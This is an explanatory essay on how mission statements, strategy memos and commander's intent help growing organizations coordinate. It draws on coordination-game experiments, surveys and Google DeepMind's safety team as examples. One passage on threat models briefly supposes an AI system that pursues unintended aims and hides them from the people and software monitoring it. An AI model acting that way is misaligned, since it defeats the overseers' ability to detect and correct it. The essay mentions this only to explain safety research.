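# Mission Statements, Strategy Memos and Commander's Intent as Tools for Aligning Growing Organizations

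## The three documents and what each is meant to do

Leaders write mission statements, strategy memos and statements of commander's intent so that people they no longer supervise will still make decisions that fit together. All three are short documents. Companies, charities and public agencies write mission statements, while managers and research leads write strategy memos. Commander's intent comes from armies, and wildland firefighters, who also work out of reach of their superiors, have adopted it.

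Organizations come to need these documents as they grow. A founder with ten employees can answer every question in person. Suppose each employee brings two questions a week and each takes a quarter of an hour to answer. That takes five hours of the founder's week. With a hundred employees it takes fifty, which leaves no time for other work. A bigger problem is probably that by then the employee usually knows more about the question than the founder does. *ADP 6-0* (2019), a U.S. Army manual on command, gives the same two reasons for leaving decisions to junior leaders: nobody in a battle knows enough to make every important decision, and nobody could keep up with the number of them. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, thought that a commander who keeps stepping in takes on other people's work until he has more than he can finish.

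Once the founder delegates, a different difficulty arises. One product team decides to pursue hospitals as customers, while another, just as reasonably, drops the record-keeping feature that hospitals need. This is a coordination problem, in which people want their actions to be compatible but are unsure what the others will do. A shared text is one remedy, along with budgets, rules and meetings.

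### What each document is

A mission statement is a short text in which an organization's leaders state why it exists and whom or what it serves. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has one at the top of its *Careers* page: "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Scholars often define the term more broadly. One definition collected in *Mission statements and performance in non-profit organisations* (Patel, Booker and colleagues, 2015) also covers the organization's identity, line of business and competencies. Modern writing on mission statements goes back at least to Peter Drucker's 1974 management textbook, the oldest work cited in *Effectiveness of mission statements in organizations* (Braun, Wesche and colleagues, 2012). Patel and colleagues report that by 2013 the consultancy Bain & Company had ranked the mission statement among the ten most popular management tools for over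 twenty years.

A strategy memo is a written argument for a few main choices, meant to guide the many smaller choices that follow. It has no founding text; it grew out of corporate planning, which borrowed the word "strategy" from the military. Shah (2025), *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, is a job advertisement that contains a usable example. Rohin Shah helps lead a research team at Google DeepMind whose members mostly choose their own projects, provided they can convince him that the work could do some good and can find enough collaborators. He favours projects whose results Google DeepMind will fairly clearly want to build into its own practice at some point, or that depend on something a large laboratory has and others lack, such as enormous computing power or access to the best models. When a team member wants to do important work that meets neither condition, Shah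 is more likely to suggest an outside collaboration.

That passage isn't labelled a strategy memo, but it has the parts of one: a choice, the good work that the choice excludes, and a reason. Shah used to think that a talented team should work on whatever seemed most important. He changed his mind because plenty of important work meets his two conditions and the rest does not look massively more important. Stating the reason, and not just the rule, lets readers tell that the choice needs another look if the work outside those conditions comes to look far more important.

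A commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meaning the conditions that should hold when the work is done. Subordinates use it when the plan no longer fits the situation. The U.S. Army suggests that a statement longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and wants soldiers two levels below the author to remember it easily. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* emphasizes that the purpose endures while the tasks may change as events develop.

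The Army's manual uses a letter from Ulysses Grant to William Sherman as a model. Grant wrote it in April 1864, while planning the Union's campaign in the American Civil War. He wanted Sherman to break up the Confederate army under Joseph Johnston, then get as far into enemy country as he could and damage the resources that sustained the war. Grant did not give him a plan of campaign and promised to "leave you free to execute it in your own way", but he asked to see Sherman's plan early. Sherman replied with his plan six days later. He inferred from Grant's wish to work all the armies together that he should keep Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else, and said he would.

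Commander's intent is part of mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. The idea descends mainly from the Prussian army, though War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) also traces it to American sources. Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* dates the idea's entry into U.S. Army doctrine to 1982.

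The documents also differ in how long they should last. A mission statement should outlast many projects, a strategy memo is good for as long as its argument holds, and a commander's intent applies only until the operation ends. A leader who tries to combine all three on one page will usually end up with something too general to guide this month's work or too specific to last.

### Four jobs

Leaders hope for different things from these texts, and it is hard to judge a text without knowing which of them its author wanted.

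Advocates of mission statements often claim that they motivate people, who may work harder or stay longer if they know what their work is for. Sceptics, whose case Patel and colleagues also set out, reply that the statements are empty posturing and breed cynicism when managers act against the values they have announced.

A text can also attract and filter recruits. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list the ways they think their team at Google DeepMind differs from other companies' safety teams. For instance, the team prefers producing evidence to advocacy and concentrates on AI systems much more capable than today's. They say their main reason for writing this down is to select candidates who like the approach. A statement that every applicant agrees with may bring in more applications, but filtering requires one that some competent people will dislike.

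Guiding choices is harder. The reader faces a case the author did not foresee, cannot reach the author, and has to choose. If two readers in that position choose differently, and the difference matters, the document has failed to guide them, even if they both admire it.

The remaining job is to make expectations common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Guidance alone doesn't do this. If a founder sends the same memo privately to each of ten team leads, every lead knows what the founder wants, but none can count on the other nine having received it. Each therefore keeps a fallback plan and perhaps duplicates a neighbour's work. If the founder instead reads the memo aloud with all ten in the room, they can drop the fallbacks. The U.S. Army makes a similar point about neighbouring units, whose commanders can coordinate without detailed instructions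 from above if they trust one another.

Google DeepMind's six-word mission, "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", works reasonably well on a recruiting page because it gives the reader a cause and a hint of caution. But suppose a researcher there wants to spend a year on "grokking", the sudden jump that some neural networks make from memorizing their training examples to solving new ones. The project arguably fits the mission, but so does nearly everything else the researcher might propose, so the mission doesn't help decide whether to do it. Under Shah's two conditions, the answer is probably no. He considers his team's explanation of grokking the best available, but he cites that work as an example from the period when he thought the team should work on whatever seemed most important. His two conditions, however, would not suit a recruiting page.

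### Threat models and safety agendas

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers disagree a good deal about where the harm would come from. A threat model is an account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. In one threat model, criminals use an AI system to break into a hospital's computers. In another, a system pursues aims that its developers never intended and hides this from the people and software monitoring it. A researcher worried about the criminals might build filters that catch dangerous requests, while one worried about hidden aims might study how to read a system's reasoning. Both would describe their work as safety, though each could think the other was working on the wrong problem.

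A published safety agenda is a public document in which an AI safety team sets out the risks it works on and the research it plans. Shah's team has published two, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in 2025 and later the *GDM AI Control Roadmap*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) An agenda is closest to a strategy memo, but outsiders also read it, including applicants, rival laboratories and governments. A team can use an agenda internally before publishing it. Early in 2025, Shah mentioned that the team was already planning its research from an internal draft of a roadmap it had not yet published.

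Growth makes such a document attractive. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the whole field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. These are one person's estimates. Technical research doubled from 300 to 600 workers, while non-technical work grew from 100 to 500. Shah's team, by its own count, grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% in the first part of 2024, when it had between 30 and 50 members, depending on who is counted as part of the team. Wiblin, who interviewed Shah for a podcast, describes Google DeepMind as hiring less than its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI, so the pace may well have dropped since.

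If a team grows by a third in a year and nobody leaves, a quarter of its members at the end of the year are new. Shah's team grew by 39% and then 37%, which multiplied its size by 1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90. Nearly half of its members in mid-2024 had therefore been there for less than two years, and more than that if anyone had left. They had missed the conversations in which earlier members worked out which threat models they took seriously. This is awkward in a research team because a project that doesn't fit can run for a year before anyone notices.

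Shah guesses that his own views drive about half of his team's priorities, though he calls the number made up. His influence comes through formal authority, persuasion and other people's deference, and much of it presumably depends on conversations, for which a lead has limited time. He also warns that if a team grows by more than about a quarter in a short enough time, the next hire can do more harm than good. A written agenda is an attempt to raise that limit.

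Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, say they have found their two documents very useful for organizing the team's work and keeping it pointed at the right goals. As team leads, they are well placed to notice, but they are judging their own team's planning and have no comparison with a team that lacked such documents. A shared focus can also lead a whole team to make the same mistake. Farquhar and Shah concede that concentrating on future systems has probably made them late to some valuable work on present ones.

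### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about these documents comes from several kinds of research, and they fail in different places.

In a laboratory game, volunteers play for small sums, and each person's earnings depend on matching the others. The experimenter gives a message to some randomly chosen groups, so a difference between those groups and the rest is good evidence that the message caused it. But the players are usually strangers who will never meet again, and the "organization" lasts an hour. These results are most useful for the narrow question of whether words alone can get people to coordinate, and what kind of words can do it.

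A field experiment randomly assigns some employees in a workplace to receive a new statement or a talk from their manager, while others carry on as before. The behaviour and the stakes are real, but the result comes from one firm over a few months and may depend on how employees already felt about the management.

Surveys of firms and charities are cheaper and far more common. In a typical one, Patel and colleagues sent an online questionnaire to members of an international non-profit network and received 117 usable replies from 30 countries. Each respondent scored the network's mission statement on seven questions and its performance on four, and the mission score accounted for 23% of the variation in the performance score. A correlation like this could appear even if the statement had no effect, because the same person supplied both scores in one sitting. Members who like the network may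 rate everything highly, and a network that is doing well may make its mission look good. Some of the mailing lists may also have had 500 or more subscribers, so those who replied were quite possibly the most enthusiastic. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias, and they had few alternatives because the network collects very little data on its results. Several respondents remarked that the statement was not visible, that people did not refer to it, and that it missed what the network was really about.

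Braun and colleagues conclude from their review that a mission statement's effect depends on why leaders wrote it, how they developed and introduced it, what it contains, and what individuals think of it. Surveys that only compare organizations with and without a statement also fail to account for these differences.

Military researchers can test more directly whether a document guides choices. In a simulation, officers receive a commander's orders, respond to an invented event, and decide what to do, and the researcher can compare their decisions with what the commander wanted. Shattuck used this method to study four active-duty battalions. Such a study can show whether officers understood the commander's intent well enough to use it, but with four battalions and no comparison group working without an intent, it cannot show how much an intent improves a unit's fighting. Armies also train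 people for years in a common doctrine, so a misunderstanding that persists there is likely to be worse in a young company, and a success there may not transfer.

Case records come last, and include letters, orders, memos, hiring posts and the recollections of the people who wrote them. Only these records preserve the actual wording and what people did next. Grant's letter and Sherman's reply are a good example because the reply lets a reader check that Sherman had understood. The letters do not show whether a detailed order would have served Grant worse. They are also still used as a model because the campaign went well, and manuals are less likely to include equally graceful letters that preceded defeats.

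## Finding out whether growth has created a coordination problem

Suppose a founder learns that one product team is trying to sell to hospitals while another has dropped the record-keeping feature that hospitals need. The founder will probably want to write a memo, but whether it helps depends on why the second team dropped the feature.

Suppose a founder wants to sell to hospitals, but the product team neglects a feature they need. Perhaps nobody told the team that hospitals need it. Then the problem is missing information, which a two-line email would have fixed. Perhaps the team knew, but its bonus depends on sign-ups from small clinics, which don't use the feature. That is a conflict of interest, and the team will keep finding reasons to neglect hospitals however well the founder writes. Or perhaps the team wanted to serve hospitals but held back because it doubted that the sales staff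 would still be pursuing them when the feature was ready. Only this last case is a coordination problem, and it is the one a document helps with most.

### Telling the three troubles apart

All three can produce the same dropped feature, so a leader has to work out what people would do if something changed. Roberto Weber, an economist at the University of Zurich, gives a precise example of the difference in *The Economics of Effective Leadership* (2015). A boss and a worker each decide whether to spend the weekend at the office, and some weekends are more productive than others.

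On a highly productive weekend, the worker gets 300 units of benefit from working and 250 from relaxing if the boss works. If the boss relaxes, the worker gets 150 from working and 100 from relaxing. Working is better for him in both cases, so a worker who relaxes on such a weekend presumably doesn't know how productive it is, and telling him is enough to get him to work.

On a moderately productive weekend, the boss and the worker each get 150 if both work and 100 if neither does, but a worker who relaxes while the boss works gets 175. He can know all the facts, be certain that the boss will come in, and still stay at home. This is a conflict of interest rather than a coordination problem, in which a person who is certain that the others will do their part has no reason to deviate.

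A leader can test for a coordination problem by asking each team lead three questions separately, before they discuss the matter in a meeting. Which plan would you want if everyone followed it? Which plan do you expect the other teams to follow? What would you do if you were certain that they would follow the one you want? If nearly all the leads name the same plan in answer to the first question but make very different guesses about each other, growth has probably created a coordination problem. If they want different plans, the leader can give everyone the relevant facts and ask again, because some of the disagreement may come from ignorance. Leads with a conflict of interest have a reason to give the answer the leader hopes for, so it is also worth checking what their pay and promotion depend on, and what they did the last time the others kept to a plan.

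In a coordination problem, readers already want to do what the text recommends as long as others do it too, so a text that changes what they expect of each other can change their behaviour. A conflict of interest usually requires a decision that leaves somebody worse off. Missing information is an intermediate case, because a document can supply a fact, but in a growing organization the person who has the fact is often a junior employee, and the document's author doesn't know it is missing.

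Sharing information can even make a conflict of interest worse. Weber describes an experiment in which Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund had people play the weekend example for money. When the boss chose to work, workers who knew how productive the weekend was followed only a third of the time. When only the boss knew, workers followed 81% of the time, because the boss's choice suggested that the work was worth doing. On moderately productive weekends, this left both the boss and the workers better off. A memo telling workers the value of each weekend's work would have reduced their effort.

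### Why size alone can cause the trouble

Economists study coordination problems with the minimum-effort game, which John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil introduced to the laboratory in 1990. Each player privately picks a whole number from 1 to 7, which stands for effort. In the version that Weber (2006) used in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, a player earns, in dollars per round:

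0.20 × (the lowest number anyone in the group picked) − 0.10 × (the player's own number) + 0.20

Everyone earns $0.90 if all players pick 7, and $0.30 if they all pick 1. Someone who picks 7 while another player picks 1 loses $0.30. Real work is like this when the slowest or most careless person determines the result, as when a report can't go out until every section is finished.

The players have no conflict of interest, since a player who drops to 6 while everyone else stays at 7 earns $0.80 instead of $0.90. Everyone also has the table of payoffs, so no one lacks information about the game. If everybody picks the same number, nobody gains by changing alone. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and the game has seven of them, one for each number. The only difficulty is guessing what the others will do.

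Suppose a player thinks each of the others will independently pick 7 with probability p and otherwise pick 1. In a group of n, the probability that all the others pick 7 is q = p^(n−1). Picking 7 then earns 0.90q − 0.30(1 − q) on average, or 1.20q − 0.30, while picking 1 always earns 0.30. Picking 7 therefore earns at least as much as picking 1 only if q is at least one half. Picking a number in between never earns more on average than the better of those two choices. Picking 4, for example, earns 0.60q.

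So p must be at least (1/2)^(1/(n−1)), which is 0.50 for 2 players, 0.94 for 12 and 0.99 for 50. Somebody who is 95% sure that each colleague will pick 7 should also pick 7 in a group of 12, because the probability that all eleven others do so is 0.95^11, or 57%. In a group of 50 that probability is 8%, so the same person should pick 1, even though nobody has become lazier or less trustworthy.

Weber collected the results of earlier experiments with close variants of the game. The table shows the lowest number chosen in each group in the fifth round, and how confident a player would need to be in each other player under Weber's own payoffs.

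| Players | Confidence needed | Groups | Lowest number was 7 | Lowest number was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 0.87 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.91 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 0.92 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 0.95 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

There were few groups at the larger sizes, but all fourteen groups of eight or more ended at the bottom. In *Coordination Games Played by Children and Teenagers*, Glätzle-Rützler, Sutter and Zoller (2024) had 718 Austrian pupils aged 9 to 18 play a simpler game with two options, once in a pair and once in a group of five. The pupils also did better in smaller groups, choosing the better but riskier option more often in pairs. They were more likely to choose it if they expected the others to, and age made no reliable difference.

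The arithmetic, which assumes that the other players decide independently, also suggests how a shared document could work. Suppose instead that everyone has just heard the same announcement, and that each player expects either all or none of the others to follow it. Then q equals p, and a confidence of one half is enough whether the group has 2 members or 50. People rarely expect that much uniformity, but anything that makes colleagues likely to make the same choice lowers the confidence each person needs. An announcement has this effect only if it is common knowledge.

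### Growing a group that already works

If large groups always fail to coordinate in the laboratory, it is odd that large firms exist. Weber thought the way firms grow might explain this. Two people can usually settle on 7, and a newcomer who sees them do so may expect it to continue.

He tested this with groups of twelve students. Five groups played as twelve from the start, for 12 rounds. Twelve other groups played 22 rounds, beginning with two players while the other ten waited. After several rounds he began adding players, nearly always one at a time, on a schedule everyone had seen in advance. In nine of these groups, the waiting students sat in the same room and the experimenter wrote each round's lowest number on the board, so everyone knew the group's history and knew that the newcomers knew it. In the other three, newcomers waited in another room and joined without knowing any earlier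 result.

The pairs did well in both kinds of grown group. All but one held 7 for at least two rounds in a row before anyone joined, and that one held 6. The groups then diverged. The table shows the lowest number picked in each group's fourth round with all twelve members.

| Type of group | Groups | Lowest number in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve from the start | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers knew the history | 9 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
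| Grown, newcomers did not know it | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The fixed group at 4 also fell to 1 later. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three held 7 as they grew to twelve members, which no group of that size had managed before. One of the three slipped before the round in the table. Three others had already fallen to 1 by the time they reached twelve, even though Weber had designed the growth schedule to help them. Growth with uninformed newcomers failed every time. The lowest number in those groups had fallen below 7 by the time they had four members and to 1 by the time they had eight. In each group, at least six of the ten newcomers picked a number below 7 on their first turn.

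In one of the groups that failed, the lowest number had dropped by one several times when somebody joined. After a while, several players learned to expect this and lowered their choices in advance. Weber saw the same thing in a follow-up experiment, in which a student manager decided when to add people. All four managers added people too fast, and the lowest number fell. Two then started again more slowly, and their groups reached twelve members with lowest numbers of 6 and 7.

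The statistical evidence is weaker than the pattern in the table suggests. If each player's choice counts as a separate observation, the groups with informed newcomers did significantly better than both other kinds. But players in a group react to each other, so the fairer comparison counts each group once. Weber's one-tailed test then gives a p-value just under 0.10 against the fixed groups and just under 0.07 against the groups with uninformed newcomers, neither of which meets the usual 0.05 standard. He calls this test extremely conservative, which is reasonable with only seventeen groups.

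The comparison is also flawed because Weber added the uninformed groups later, at the suggestion of two referees, and ran them all at Carnegie Mellon University. Two of the informed groups also played there, on the same growth schedule. Both stayed at 7 up to full size, while all three uninformed groups ended at 1. This is the closest match in the data and it favours Weber's explanation, though it rests on five groups.

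The most likely lesson for a growing firm is that newcomers need to know what the group has been doing, and existing members need to know that the newcomers know it. Induction takes longer in a real organization than reading a row of numbers on a board.

### Whether a speech or a message can repair it

Many leaders discover the problem late, when the group is already large and people have stopped relying on each other. Addressing everyone at that point may not fix it. *The Illusion of Leadership* (Weber, Camerer and colleagues, 2001) tested such a speech in small and large groups. After two or three rounds of a game, a randomly chosen player briefly urged the others to pick the number that would be best for everyone if they all chose it. Effort rose in both small and large groups right after the speech, but the large groups soon fell back, while the small ones succeeded, as small groups generally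 do.

The players then credited or blamed the speakers for the effect of group size. They had rated the speakers about equally just after the speeches, but by the end, speakers in small groups scored almost 1.5 points higher on a nine-point scale, though they had been assigned to their groups at random. In a second experiment, members of large groups voted more often to replace the leader, even though the vote cost them a little money. The same mistake seems to occur outside the laboratory. Weber cites a study by Justin Wolfers which found that American voters reward and punish state governors for changes in the price of oil. A founder whose company has grown from eight people to sixty should therefore be slow to conclude that the new managers are worse than the old ones. The founder can just as easily make the opposite mistake and take credit for early success that may have come from having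 a group that was easy to lead.

Messages work better when the leader can keep sending them. In Brandts and Cooper (2005), *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*, each experimental firm had four employees, who each chose how many of 40 hours to work hard, and a manager, who earned more when the lowest of the four choices was higher. For the first ten rounds the manager could only watch, and in 77 of 86 firms the lowest choice had fallen to zero by the tenth. For up to twenty rounds after that, all managers could raise the bonus tied to the lowest choice, and some could also write to their employees.

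Raising the bonus made working more hours only somewhat less risky for employees. At the starting rate, an employee thinking of moving from 0 to 10 hours had to be 94% sure that each of the other three would do the same. At the highest rate that still left the manager a profit, the employee had to be 71% sure. Managers who could only offer a bonus got an average minimum of 4.2 hours out of 40. Those who could also write to employees got roughly 12, and those whose employees could write back got more still. The advantage remained after the researchers controlled for each firm's starting point.

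The best messages were simple. According to the 2007 journal version, they asked for a specific high effort, pointed out that everyone gains from it, and implied that the pay was good. The managers chose their own words, so the better messages may partly have come from better managers. Written messages also didn't guarantee high effort, since the minimum averaged only 12 of a possible 40 hours.

Dong, Montero and Possajennikov got a less encouraging result with leaders who were also players and who either suggested a number or set an example. These leaders helped new groups, but groups with a history of low effort did not recover. A single follower who ignores the leader can undo the leader's effect, because the others then have good reason to ignore the leader too. Credibility probably matters here. Cooper, Hamman and Weber found that leaders protected their credibility by sometimes not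 advising followers to invest, even when investing might have been profitable, and that followers were then more likely to act on the next recommendation.

Groups can do better if everyone speaks. Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, put nine players in a game with Weber's payoffs plus 40 cents a round. Before each round, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 to indicate a planned choice, without having to keep to it, and everyone saw how many players had sent each number. The messages were rarely unanimous, but they still helped groups towards the best outcome, in a game where groups of that size otherwise sink to 1. The tally showed each player what the other eight intended, whereas a leader's speech showed only what the leader wanted. This may explain the better result, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as the tally coming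 back every round while the speech came once.

Written advice is the closest thing to a memo in these experiments. Brandts and Cooper mention a study by Ananish Chaudhuri, Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher in which people who had finished the game advised the players who came after them. The advisers also earned whatever their successors earned, so they had an incentive to be helpful. Advice improved coordination if it was good enough and was common knowledge. A founder who has diagnosed a coordination problem should therefore probably have the team leads reply to the memo where the others can see, saying what they will now do.

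### Merged groups and private language

Acquiring a company or joining two teams brings in many people at once, each with their own history. In a 1994 experiment, Marc Knez and Colin Camerer merged pairs of small groups playing a coordination game, and 80% of the merged groups fell to the lowest number players could choose.

Fehr (2011), in *The Persistence of "Bad" Precedents and the Need for Communication*, tested whether people anticipate coordination problems when groups merge. Groups of three played ten rounds of a game in which each player chose a number. Fehr then merged each more successful group with a less successful one and told both how the other had done. Without messages, most merged groups settled on a low number. When everyone could announce a plan before choosing, most reached the best number, whatever their past. In another version, players voted on whether to allow messages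 for a small fee. Only about half voted for them, and players from the successful groups were especially likely to vote against. When some sessions repeated the merged part of the game, 28% chose to pay. People who have never had a coordination problem seem to underestimate it, so members of the best-run team may be the worst judges of whether a merger needs a document.

Merged groups can also fail because they use words differently. Fehr describes a 2003 experiment in which Weber and Camerer had one person describe pictures for another to identify, and paid both more for finishing sooner. With practice, each group developed its own shorthand and became faster. When the experimenters merged the groups, the newcomers didn't understand the shorthand and the task took longer again.

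Nobody notices that this information is missing. Suppose two merged teams each promise to finish evaluating a product by Friday, but one means running the tests and the other means having a reviewed report. If asked separately, both leads will name the same plan and expect the other to follow it, so the three questions would not reveal the problem. A leader should ask what each team will hand over on Friday, and a document for merged teams should define the terms that both already use.

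### From twelve students to a research team

These players earned at most about a dollar a round. In several experiments they could not talk to each other, and they usually saw only the lowest number, not who had picked it. Brandts and Cooper chose these conditions as a worst case. Colleagues can talk, see who is doing what, and replace someone who keeps letting the others down, so a real team should find coordination easier than the table of group sizes suggests.

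Students may also be worse than professionals at running a firm. *Are experienced managers experts at overcoming coordination failure?* (2006) found that executives with at least ten years of work experience, playing the manager in a similar game, did better than undergraduates at getting a firm out of coordination failure.

The payoff rule is a bigger difference. In much research, one weak project doesn't harm the others, and one very good project can make up for several that fail. Blume and Ortmann ran a second version of their game in which earnings depended on the middle choice, so one low choice did no harm and the best outcome was less risky. A research team is closer to the minimum-effort game when every part has to succeed, for example when several groups test an AI system before release and one skipped test could let a dangerous fault through. Growth is most likely to damage tasks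 like these, so it is useful to identify them.

The experiments also don't show how fast a team can safely grow. Rohin Shah's warning about growth of more than 25% may well be right, but Weber's players usually coped with going from two to three, a 50% increase. Percentages therefore probably don't carry over from the game.

Most importantly, everyone in the game agrees that 7 is best, while researchers often disagree about what is best. Suppose a new member of a safety team knows exactly which threat model the existing members work from, knows that they all expect her to work from it too, and thinks it is mistaken. Retelling the team's history or sending her a memo that repeats the plan will not help. She and her colleagues may have the same facts and hopes and still judge the risks differently. They need to argue about the threat model, and if the argument doesn't settle it, somebody has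 to decide.

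## Writing a mission statement, and what it changes in employees' behaviour

Two researchers who disagree about a threat model can usually both endorse the same mission statement, so a leader can't settle their argument by writing one. Most leaders who write mission statements hope instead that people will work harder, stay longer, or look after the parts of the job that nobody checks. Field experiments give some support for this hope, but the best of them involved much more than publishing a statement.

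### Choosing the words

Many companies begin with a list of values. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, these lists most often have five.

Listing five values is a problem because any two can conflict, and five values make ten pairs. Suppose a company lists quality, speed, openness, thrift and care for customers. An engineer who wants to delay a release and a salesperson who wants it out on Friday can both correctly cite the list, one for quality and the other for speed. Two values make only one pair, which leaves room to state which one usually comes first.

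Carton, Murphy and Clark (2014), in *A (Blurry) Vision of the Future*, studied how many values leaders communicate and whether they describe the future in images or abstract words. In their experiment, 62 groups of full-time employees designed a toy for a company after reading its vision. Some read about toys that would make children laugh and parents smile, while others read about toys that customers would enjoy. Groups did best when the vision combined vivid images with few values. The researchers found the same pattern among 151 hospitals, though well-run hospitals may write better vision statements. They think the combination helps people fit their work together by giving them the same picture of the goal, whereas each reader interprets a word like "excellence" differently.

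A founder who wants to sell record-keeping software to hospitals might first write "We deliver innovative, trusted and patient-centred solutions for modern health care." A version that describes a scene might be "A nurse starting the night shift can see within a minute what happened to each patient that day." A product team that was about to drop the record-keeping feature could see from this version why the feature matters. However, the billing staff won't find their own work in it, and it stops fitting if the company moves into small clinics that have no night shift. Since a mission statement should outlast many projects, the scene should still be worth bringing about after the product has changed. It also helps if a stranger could watch the scene and judge whether it had happened.

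Leaders can be concrete about conduct as well as results. Karasik, Rouen and Whillans (2025), in *Establishing Corporate Culture Through Communication*, registered an experiment with 461 employees of two construction-supply companies in which staff held shares. In the second half of 2024, some employees received shareholder letters that emphasized norms, meaning concrete expectations about behaviour. Others received letters about abstract values, and a control group got no letter. Rouen described the results in an interview, OneStop ESG's *Harvard Research Shows Employee Ownership Works Only With the Right Management Practices*. One norm was "prioritize safety", and one value was "make room for everyone". Employees who got the norms letters were 13 percentage points less likely to leave than those who got the values letters, and they identified more strongly with the company's culture. When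 Hurricane Helene shut down operations, turnover jumped in the values group and stayed stable in the norms group. Rouen concludes that the further people work from the strategy, the more concrete their leaders have to be.

The design provides only weak support for that conclusion. The private equity firm that owned both companies randomly assigned whole locations, not individual employees, and there were only 17 locations. All five control locations belonged to the company that sent no letters, so any comparison with the control group is also a comparison between two companies. Of the other 12 locations, four got norms letters and eight got values letters. If the four were of average size, about 108 people got the norms letters, and 13 points is about 14 people. One well-liked manager or one depot closure could account for much of that. The gap may also have widened because the hurricane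 did more damage near the locations that happened to get the values letters.

Without a usable control group, nobody can tell whether the norms letters made people more likely to stay or the values letters made them more likely to leave. Rouen gave no margin of error in the interview, and the researchers registered the trial in June 2025, after it had ended, so the registration did not commit them to an analysis in advance. The result fits the toy experiment, and a leader undecided between abstract and concrete wording could reasonably use it to decide, but it is little help in estimating how much turnover to expect.

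### What surveys of firms can show

Researchers have paid far more attention to whether mission statements improve firms' performance than to how they change employees' behaviour. *Looking for the value of mission statements* (Desmidt, Prinzie and Decramer, 2011) combined twenty years of work on performance and found a small positive relation, though its size depended on the measures used. *The relationship between mission statements and firm performance* (Bart and Baetz, 1998) surveyed 136 large Canadian organizations and found that some features of mission statements were associated with better performance and others were not. This is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds, because a researcher who compares twenty features with performance should expect about one to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

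These surveys cover documents that employees may not believe or even know. *Corporate Purpose and Financial Performance* (Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, 2019) therefore measured what employees thought instead. It used 456,666 survey responses from 429 listed American companies that had applied for *Fortune* magazine's list of the best employers between 2006 and 2011. It measured purpose as the average rating of four statements, such as "My work has special meaning: this is 'not just a job'". The paper compared this average with two measures of performance, return on assets (yearly operating profit divided by the value of what the firm owns) and Tobin's Q (the market value of a firm's assets divided by their value in its accounts).

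Purpose had no reliable relation to either. The researchers then looked for groups of questions that employees tended to answer alike, and found the purpose questions in two of them. In some firms, purpose went with camaraderie, and employees who found their work meaningful also said that the place was fun and felt like a family. In others, it went with clarity, and those employees also said that management knew where the organization was going and how to get there, that it made its expectations clear, and that they had the resources to do their jobs.

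Firms that scored higher on purpose with clarity performed better, while purpose with camaraderie was unrelated to performance. Moving from the bottom tenth of firms to the top tenth on purpose with clarity was associated with a return on assets 3.8 percentage points higher, in a sample where the average was about 10%. This association came from the answers of middle managers and salaried professionals, not those of executives, sales staff or hourly workers, even though executives reported the strongest sense of purpose.

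Firms whose middle managers have a clear sense of purpose can earn higher profits even if that clarity has no effect on profits. Suppose there are 100 firms, half of them well managed. The well-managed firms earn 12% on their assets and the others earn 8%, whether or not they have a mission statement. Now suppose 40 of the well-managed firms have a clear mission statement, but only 20 of the others do. The 60 firms with a statement earn 10.7% on average, and the 40 without one earn 9%. In a survey of these firms, mission statements would be associated with higher profits, but adopting one would not raise a firm's profits.

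As in Patel and colleagues' survey of a non-profit network, success may also make the purpose seem clear, and cheerful people may give high scores to everything. To account for cheerfulness, Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for employees' ratings of an unrelated statement, that their workplace was physically safe.

They also tried to get around the problem by controlling for each firm's performance in the previous year, which should absorb most of the effect of lasting advantages such as good management. The firm-level relation with return on assets then disappeared, and the relation with Tobin's Q remained but shrank by about three quarters. This test may be too strict, because if clarity had already raised profits a year earlier, the control would remove part of a real effect. They also compared each firm with itself over time, which rules out any advantage that stays constant. The relation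 still held, but only 29 firms had applied in all six years.

The researchers' most interesting argument is about middle managers. If good prospects were creating the sense of purpose, it should be strongest among executives, who know the prospects best and whose pay depends on them, but it isn't. The researchers suggest that a firm depends on what its middle managers believe about it because their work is hard to specify in a contract. This is plausible, but it is equally possible that middle managers are just the best placed to notice whether a firm is well run, in which case their answers would predict performance without causing it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and that their sample consists of large, successful firms that wanted to be on a list of good employers.

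The study weakens the case for a common kind of mission statement, which aims only to make people feel good about their work. If that feeling alone did much for profits, some sign of it would probably have appeared in the nearly half a million responses.

### Teaching the mission to health workers

Measuring how a mission affects behaviour requires choosing at random who hears about it. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, did this with the 710 community health workers of Haripur, a district in northern Pakistan. The workers, all women, each look after about 156 households. They are supposed to visit every household each month to check on pregnant women and small children and give advice on preventing disease. They are full-time state employees with a fixed salary, and by local accounts nobody quits or gets fired. Supervisors rarely check whether they make their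 visits. Before the experiment, they visited a little over a third of their households in a month.

The district's health officer recorded a short video telling workers that the programme exists so that "no mother or child is left without basic health services". This is a good example of concrete wording because it names the people the programme serves, and a worker can tell whether a particular household has been left out.

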